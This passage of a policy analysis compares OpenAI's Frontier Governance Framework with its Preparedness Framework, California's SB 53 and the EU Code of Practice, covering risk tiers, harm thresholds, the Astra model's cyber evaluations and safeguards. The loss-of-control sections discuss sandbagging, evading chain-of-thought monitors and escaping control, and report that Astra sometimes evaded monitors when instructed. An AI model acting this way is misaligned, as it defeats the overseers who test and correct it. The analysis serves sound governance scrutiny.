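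"In some cases" is therefore a defensible description of OpenAI's European duties, but not of its Californian ones. Models can be used internally long before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. The Preparedness Framework is stricter about internal use. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, although these would not necessarily apply to a model still being tested, such as the one in the Hugging Face breach.

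### The four risk categories

OpenAI currently addresses four kinds of systemic risk for models in scope. It took most of the wording for these categories from the Code's list of "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must consider.

| Category | OpenAI's definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems, for example by making them much easier to mount or more damaging | Code, almost word for word |
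| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making the weapons or materials much easier to develop, acquire or use | Code, almost word for word |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion or undermine democracy | Code, shortened and with different examples |
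| Loss of control | Inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when it evades its developer or user, or acts autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Code for the first part, SB 53 for the rest |

California's SB 53 has a shorter list, with three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; committing a cyberattack or one of the crimes in the table without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include manipulation, so OpenAI's framework covers it because of the EU rules.

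The two laws also differ on cyberattacks. The July draft of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the enacted law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The European wording, which OpenAI used, also covers models that enable human attackers. If a gang closely directs a model while attacking a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside California's definition, but it falls within OpenAI's.

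In other respects, OpenAI's list is narrower than the Code's. Besides the four risks the Code specifies, signatories must look for others that a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples include risks to privacy, mental health and the environment, as well as the concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says it arrived at its four categories through a "holistic" assessment, but doesn't say which other risks it considered or why it left them out. The unpublished European version may explain this.

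### How much harm counts

A danger in one of these categories may also have to reach a minimum size to be covered. That minimum differs widely across OpenAI's two policies and the two laws.

| Definition | Harm to people | Financial harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Framework: systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident to which the model materially contributes |
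| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | The same, plus one of the three kinds of conduct |
| AI Act: systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market and able to spread at scale |
| Preparedness Framework: severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Further criteria for tracking a category |

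OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so they are examples of severe harm rather than a strict minimum. SB 53 does set a strict minimum, but it lets a developer leave out lawful federal government activity, harm from its model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm, and information that is publicly accessible in similar form. Information available only from other foundation models does not count as publicly accessible.

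Three invented cases show how the definitions differ. All four definitions concern risk, so the question in each case is whether a developer would have to consider the possibility of such an event beforehand.

| Case | Governance Framework | SB 53 | AI Act and Code | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve-agent attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Yes | No |
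| A similar attack injures 200 and kills none | Unclear | Yes, if more than 50 injuries are serious | Yes | No |
| An autonomous agent steals $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

Suppose that in the first case a small group makes the nerve agent with a model's help and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. That exceeds the threshold of 50 in both the Governance Framework and SB 53, and the Code covers chemical attacks regardless of the number of victims. If the group had killed the same number with a conventional bomb, SB 53 would not apply, because explosives are not on its list and humans carried out the attack. OpenAI's four categories don't include conventional explosives either.

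In the second case, the group releases less of the agent and 200 people survive with injuries. California's SB 53 counts serious injuries, though its list of definitions does not specify how severe an injury must be. OpenAI's figure mentions only "fatalities", but the framework is supposed to satisfy SB 53, and OpenAI says in its introduction that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. The better reading is therefore that serious injuries count too. The omission looks like careless drafting, but it could lead an employee who relied only on the section that defines the risks to conclude that the attack falls below the threshold.

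Coverage of the theft depends most on the details. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange and moves $5 billion to its own accounts. SB 53 covers unsupervised theft and defines property to include intangible property. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also covers the case. The EU's version doesn't mention theft, so the case would have to qualify either as a large-scale cyberattack or as a loss of control in which people could not stop the agent.

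If a human thief had directed the agent throughout, SB 53 would probably not apply, but OpenAI's cyber category still could. SB 53 might also not cover five hundred thefts of $10 million each, spread over a year, although the total loss would be the same. The bill's July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature kept only "single incident", which is also OpenAI's wording.

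None of the three cases meets the Preparedness Framework's threshold for harm, and even the $5 billion theft would have to be dozens of times larger to do so. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention proportionate to their size, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms. The framework could still require safeguards in cases like these, because its requirements depend on what a model can do. For example, a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known chemical weapon counts as High even if the most likely attack would kill only 60 people.

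## The risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

OpenAI has to judge a model before any harm occurs, when there are no deaths or financial losses to measure. It therefore uses risk tiers, which describe what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with Tier 3 the most dangerous. The framework has no tiers for manipulation.

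| Tier | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources do, or gives useful technical help with attacks that use known methods | Adds little to what a search engine finds, or gives experts some minor help | Finishes complex tasks reliably but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Gives small organisations a large boost by removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection |
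| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish unaided | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from control |

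There is no Tier 0, so Tier 1 has to hold every model below Tier 2, including quite harmless ones.

### Cyberattacks

At each higher cyber tier, the model does more of the work that would otherwise need skilled people. At Tier 1, people run the attack and the model helps them with known methods. OpenAI's examples range from questions about published exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to advice that lets attackers keep a campaign going for longer. This tier is so broad that a gang could use a model in a real campaign against several organisations, and the model might still belong in the lowest tier.

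At Tier 2, a model removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks a group can carry out, so a handful of people could do the damage of a much larger team. It can either run a whole operation against a "reasonably hardened" target, roughly one with decent defences, or automate the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. At Tier 3, people need only choose the goal. A model reaches this tier if it can find zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out.

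OpenAI took the description of Tier 3 almost word for word from the Critical threshold in its older Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 is nearly the same as High, but it also requires the model to provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify who must receive the help. Under a strict reading, a model that sped up a foreign intelligence service without helping a small gang would be High but not Tier 2. This difference probably matters little, because automation usually helps most where skilled staff are scarce, so it is hard to imagine a realistic model like that.

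OpenAI calls these tiers "measurable thresholds", but it gives no figures and doesn't define the key terms. A reader can't tell how strong a target's defences must be for it to count as hardened, how many systems are "many", or whether a web browser is a critical system. OpenAI does set pass marks in advance on tests it uses as proxies for the tiers. Its system cards give some of the marks for High and Critical, but the framework doesn't include them.

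Critics complained about this wording before the Governance Framework came out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, the writer was "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially the cyber one, and said the Preparedness Framework included hardly anything about the tests themselves.

### Weapons and the 2021 baseline

The weapons tiers differ in whom the model helps, so they don't form a simple scale. Tier 2 covers helping a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, make a known threat. Tier 3 covers helping an expert make a new one, or a model that needs no human involvement. Neither tier covers a model that gives an expert a great deal of help with a known threat. The nearest match is in Tier 1, which includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts". OpenAI doesn't explain this choice, but it may think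 such experts are few and could manage without a model.

Tiers 1 and 2 are also hard to tell apart from their examples, because both sets include detailed guidance and help with troubleshooting. The difference seems to be whether the help resembles working with a specialist and whether a novice would succeed because of it.

For biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The standard for Tier 3 is a new agent as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, which includes smallpox. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI estimated that the spread of the ability to develop such an agent could cause millions of deaths. A model could therefore fall well short of Tier 3 and still help someone kill more than 50 people, the figure in SB 53.

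In Tier 2, OpenAI compares what a novice can do with a model to what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Suppose that making some toxin takes ten steps, and that a novice with the search engines and textbooks of 2021 could complete three of them. With last year's model the novice completes six, and with a new model seven. The new model adds four steps over the 2021 baseline but only one over last year's model. If the baseline moved forward each year, a company could release a long series of models that each added one step, and none would count as meaningful help.

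The tiers are meant to measure how dangerous a model is, not the effect of withholding it. A fixed baseline does exaggerate the difference a particular release makes. If last year's model is already available to everyone, withholding the new one denies a novice only the improvement between the two. The comparison with the baseline also becomes harder to test every year, because researchers would need a control group that works without AI, and search engines now use AI to write answers.

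Tier 1 compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" but doesn't give a date for that baseline. Public sources now include AI models that anyone can download, so a new model no more helpful than those could fit Tier 1 on today's baseline and Tier 2 on the 2021 baseline. The cautious reading is that Tier 2 applies. SB 53 supports this reading because it doesn't count information available only from other foundation models as public.

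The category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither of the higher tiers mentions radiological or nuclear ones. OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it tests for biological risk first because a biological attack could do the most harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, it also uses the biological results as the indicator for chemical risk.

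OpenAI gives two reasons for doing little on nuclear weapons. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and a would-be builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot cannot supply. These reasons are good for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones, since a "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs neither a secret design nor fissile material. OpenAI promises to research both further and to discuss them with national security officials. In the Preparedness Framework, it envisages strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model did show that it could help someone build such weapons.

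### Loss of control

In the loss-of-control table, higher tiers describe models that are better both at working alone and at hiding what they are doing. At Tier 1, a model can recognise a test if prompted to, and may underperform slightly if instructed. At Tier 2, it can get past several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. At Tier 3, the people watching it can no longer be sure they would notice if it escaped their control.

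The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent table. Its only tracked category in this area is AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) are on the secondary list for research, with possible responses but no thresholds. OpenAI went beyond this older policy by turning some of these risks into tiers, probably because the Code of Practice names loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess.

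OpenAI labels the new tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement. The exception is puzzling, because none of the three tiers mentions AI research. The firm thresholds for self-improvement appear only in the Preparedness Framework. Everything in the loss-of-control table therefore seems provisional.

The loss-of-control table also gives no rule for a model that outperforms experts at long projects but is poor at concealment, or the reverse. The cyber and weapons tables join their alternatives with "or", so one dangerous ability is enough, but each loss-of-control tier describes autonomy and stealth together. If a model must have both, a very capable but transparent model stays in a low tier. OpenAI might intend this, since people can more easily stop a model whose plans they can see.

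In tests for the higher tiers, a model that can reliably escape detection can also hide that ability from its testers, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence the more capable the model is. The other categories have this problem to a lesser degree. To deal with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, the Preparedness Framework suggests finding a testing method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true performance.

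The loss-of-control tiers are based on what a model can do, and several of OpenAI's examples apply only when someone instructs the model or gives it an incentive. A well-behaved model could therefore reach Tier 2. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework's entries on sandbagging and undermining safeguards cover "ability and propensity", which includes whether a model is inclined to do these things.

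### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model in the dispute with the Midas Project, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) that it lacked definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out.

OpenAI examined past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The Governance Framework's description of Tier 2 repeats all three in slightly different words. OpenAI had a test for each skill. On professional-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency in exploiting real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent, up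 from 87 per cent for its predecessor. The largest gain was in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios and its predecessor completed 53 per cent.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's mark on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked the active defences and clutter of real ones. There was also some evidence against a High rating, as the model solved none of the long, multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench when tested by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, which seems sensible given the mixed results.

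Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of tests and the judgement of experts. Eleven days later, OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

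The August and September statements need different evidence. OpenAI might be unable to rule out a capability just because its tests are now too easy and can't distinguish a High model from a Critical one. To conclude that the model has the capability, OpenAI needs to see the model use it, or something close to it. But OpenAI had already acted on the weaker August statement. On 7 August it was tightening security around Astra, monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing, and pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls.

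### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence for the Critical rating and most of the results in the table. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Discover flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers | 79.1% | 85.4% |
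| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits (869 challenges) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
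| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete long, multi-stage attacks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, since ExploitBench pools five attempts and gives partial credit, but the newer test is better evidence of what the model can do with unfamiliar software. During that test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

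Benchmarks that test known software flaws can't show whether a model has reached the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. The most relevant evidence comes from two long tests in OpenAI's laboratory, against a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents to share the work. They monitored safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

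In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the developers and withheld the names of the products.

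This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without human guidance. Concluding that it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" requires some extrapolation from two targets. Irregular's tests support that conclusion to a degree, because Astra's successes there included browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The two companies' findings can both be true if Irregular means something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened", but outsiders can't check this without a definition.

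OpenAI described the finding in terms of the first route to Critical, discovering and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and nearly all of its evidence concerns that route. There is less evidence that Astra can devise novel strategies for whole attacks, and in Irregular's shorter exercises it evaded defences only 52 per cent of the time. The finding is still reasonable, because one route is enough for a Critical rating and OpenAI most needed to avoid rating the model too low. However, a company that wanted to avoid the finding could have used the same undefined words to argue for High.

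### The conditions of release

Before the release, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also encrypted saved copies of the model. Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents.

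OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create a demonstration exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. The released model therefore still has this ability, and keeping ordinary users from it depends on refusals and monitoring continuing to work.

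OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. A separate system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a task. This system runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can still happen before the system intervenes.

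OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### Which tier a model is in

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Governance Framework tier for any model. The framework itself does not assign any model to a tier, and in the Astra system card, published three months later, OpenAI rated the model only by Preparedness Framework levels. The unpublished Model Reports for the AI Office may contain tiers, since the Code of Practice expects companies to use tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

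For cyberattacks and weapons, readers can make a good guess at a model's tier from the shared wording. GPT-5.3-Codex would be in cyber Tier 2 and Astra in Tier 3. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September and rated High, would be in Tier 2.

All four would be in Tier 2 for weapons, though Astra partly as a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It passed one of those three only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training can't hide a capability. It stayed below the provisional thresholds on all four tests for Critical, which involve predictions about proteins and viruses. OpenAI concedes that those thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

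This method doesn't work for loss of control, because the older policy has no matching levels. OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement. The model solved 78 per cent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which is below the company's threshold. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what its chain of thought reveals better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions of its own accord.

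Parts of this resemble Tier 2, which includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. But Tier 2 also requires reliable evasion across a variety of methods. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught much of what it did, though they often missed deliberate underperformance. An outsider can't determine whether this is Tier 1 or Tier 2, and OpenAI hasn't publicly said.

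Even the guesses for cyberattacks and weapons may become outdated, because OpenAI was already revising the Preparedness Framework in August. If it redefines High and Critical without changing the tiers to match, readers will no longer be able to infer a model's tier from the levels in its system card.

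## How OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release

A risk tier describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI may still release a model in a high tier, as it did with Astra, if it judges that the residual risk, the danger that remains with safeguards in place, is acceptable. The Governance Framework outlines the steps from the first tests to this judgement in about three pages, and the Preparedness Framework contains much of the detail.

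### From threat model to tier

OpenAI starts with threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster, so that it knows what to test. In the Preparedness Framework's example, biological weapons, OpenAI divides the making of a weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model can supply the sensitive knowledge each stage requires. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for every risk category except manipulation.

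OpenAI next runs automated tests on every covered model before release. The tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, because OpenAI can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it would succeed. The company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Deciding early is sensible because a company with a finished product has a motive to interpret a worrying score generously.

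The tests are informative only if they reveal the model's full capabilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). If OpenAI planned to release the weights, it would also try fine-tuning the model, as an attacker could.

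OpenAI also checks the automated results against slower, more expensive evidence. Specialists may try to get dangerous help from the model (expert red-teaming), and outside evaluators may run laboratory studies. In the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives the test scores in a "Capabilities Report". The group can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. In both documents, the conclusion is a "holistic judgment" that takes into account the scores and how reliable the tests are.

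### What a test score can show

The Governance Framework says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". "Passing" here means getting a high score. This reasoning depends on the test being easier than the real task. Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel either. For the same reason, GPT-5.3-Codex's high scores on undefended practice networks did not prove that it had reached High.

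A low score rules out a tier only if it reflects the most the model could do. But OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better prompts or build better scaffolding. This is in some tension with using the result to rule out a tier, which requires an upper bound.

A safety margin can help with this. If OpenAI sets its threshold for concern well below the score where it thinks the danger begins, a model can improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its margins or explain how it chooses them. Its only example is choosing the higher tier when in doubt, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Other companies have done the same. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025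 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

Margins work less well against a model that hides its abilities, because nobody knows how much it is hiding. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

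Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a capability is present. OpenAI's rule is compatible with this because it concerns proxies, and success on an easy task doesn't prove success on a hard one. A direct demonstration, such as Astra's attack on a current web browser, is much better evidence. Failure is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying, so OpenAI's rule-out logic seems weakest for loss of control, where a model might fail deliberately.

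As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They concede that such methods can't yet close the gap alone, and that outside evaluators usually lack the necessary access. OpenAI has that access to its own models, but it doesn't mention such evidence in the Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework includes interpretability methods only as possible safeguards.

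### Safeguards, residual risk and the written justification

Under the Preparedness Framework, once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways it could cause severe harm in the planned release. It then chooses safeguards for each one, and decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and the minimum level it must reach.

To show that malicious users won't succeed, OpenAI can argue that they can't get dangerous help even with jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can argue separately that a misaligned model won't do damage, for instance because the model can't act alone or lacks the necessary permissions. OpenAI presents the evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk to its Safety Advisory Group in a "Safeguards Report".

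Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, it may deploy the model and must document why, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

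The written justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. This is one of the better parts of the procedure because it gives employees something definite to watch for after release. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the justification, but it does publish details of its assessments in system cards.

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise OpenAI's leadership, which the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The main check on leadership is the board, which can reverse its decisions. An adviser who thinks a release is too dangerous therefore has to persuade leadership or the board to stop it.

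### An invented model

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model called Heron. Every figure about Heron below is invented, and OpenAI has not published a calculation like this one.

In the threat model, small criminal groups try to shut down a regional power grid, which would cost $2 billion. OpenAI's specialists think a model would need to complete about 70 per cent of a set of simulated attacks to run such an operation. Earlier models' scores rose by up to 15 percentage points after release as users built better tools, so OpenAI sets the warning score at 55 per cent.

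Heron scores 62. A score of 40 would have let OpenAI rule out cyber Tier 2, provided it had no reason to suspect that the model was deliberately underperforming. Heron's score doesn't prove that it is in Tier 2, but later improvements could take it past 70. OpenAI brings in red-teamers, who find that Heron completes three of ten realistic attacks and gets stuck when defenders respond. The evidence is mixed, so the Safety Advisory Group recommends treating Heron as Tier 2.

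OpenAI now needs to estimate the residual risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simple formula for the misuse of AI:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

To find the harm that a model adds, they subtract the harm expected without AI. For Heron, the invented figures are:

| Situation | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
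|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Heron | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | $20 million |
| With Heron, no safeguards | 40 | 0.5% | 0.20 | $400 million |
| Added by Heron | | | 0.19 | $380 million |

If safeguards prevent 95 per cent of the added harm, Heron still adds 0.0095 successful attacks a year, or roughly one every 105 years, and an average of $19 million in damage a year. If someone then finds a reliable jailbreak and the safeguards prevent only 80 per cent, Heron would add about one successful attack every 26 years and an average of $76 million in damage a year.

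If the written justification had named a reliable jailbreak as a reason to reconsider, OpenAI would have to reassess Heron. But the Governance Framework doesn't specify how much added risk is acceptable, so one employee could accept an extra disaster every 26 years, another could reject one every 105 years, and both decisions would be consistent with the published text.

### Safeguard requirements in the two documents

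The Governance Framework also doesn't specify which safeguards Heron needs as a Tier 2 model. The Preparedness Framework is more specific, as the comparison below shows.

| Situation | Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 or High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards tailored to the model and its deployment | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
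| Tier 2 or High, cyberattacks | The same general rule | The same as for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| High, AI self-improvement | No separate tier | Security controls |
| Tier 3 or Critical | The same general rule | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, which must then apply during development |
| Required effectiveness | Low enough residual risk; no figures | A minimum for each safeguard; no figures |
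| A competitor uses weaker safeguards | Not mentioned | OpenAI may lower its own, under certain conditions |

The difference is smaller than it might appear from the table. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to types of safeguard, but the detailed measures against misuse and misalignment are "illustrative examples" that it may or may not apply to a given model. Only the security practices at the High level are a firm list. They include limiting access to what each job requires, having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and undergoing independent audits. A model rated High in cybersecurity must therefore have safeguards against misuse, but an outsider can't learn from the document how often those safeguards may fail.

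If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

This has some logic because withholding help achieves less when people can get it elsewhere. But if two companies each judge themselves against the other, both could end up with weak safeguards. The Governance Framework has no such provision, so in principle a model's residual risk must be acceptable whatever competitors do. However, OpenAI hasn't defined "acceptable", so it could still take competitors into account when deciding what is.

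The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't link its tiers to safeguards, but the older Preparedness Framework's requirements largely make up for this for cyberattacks and weapons. The omission would matter more if OpenAI weakened the Preparedness Framework, or if a model reached a high tier for loss of control.

### Whether OpenAI should set a number

Like many other AI companies, OpenAI does not define acceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

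The evidence may not support a numerical risk threshold, which is a good reason to be cautious about setting one. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For cyberattacks, they built a model of expected harm, but they chose its parameters themselves for illustration. Even the figure they started from, the worldwide cost of cybercrime, is uncertain, somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin for a defensible threshold. If OpenAI published a precise limit for biological risk, it could be tempted to adjust its uncertain estimates until each new model fell within the limit.

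Flexibility also lets a company fit its safeguards to the release. A model available only to a few vetted security firms may need less strict refusals than one anyone can use. A fixed list of safeguards could also force OpenAI to keep a measure that no longer works, or delay a better one.

A company that sets no limit on risk still accepts some level of it implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't tell whether that level is rising. This is most worrying when a release is commercially important and the evidence is ambiguous, because the procedure then leaves the most room for wishful thinking. Anterola and colleagues add that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can release models faster while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, who then come under pressure to do the same.

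Uncertainty seems a good reason not to publish a single acceptable probability of a man-made pandemic, but it hardly justifies leaving out which safeguards belong to each tier, since OpenAI already roughly specifies them in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could also publish minimum results for individual safeguards, which are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. It reported how often Astra refused adversarial cyber requests, but neither framework sets a target for this.

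### How researchers graded the Preparedness Framework

Five months before the Governance Framework appeared, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded the published frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary answer, and gave phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm commitments.

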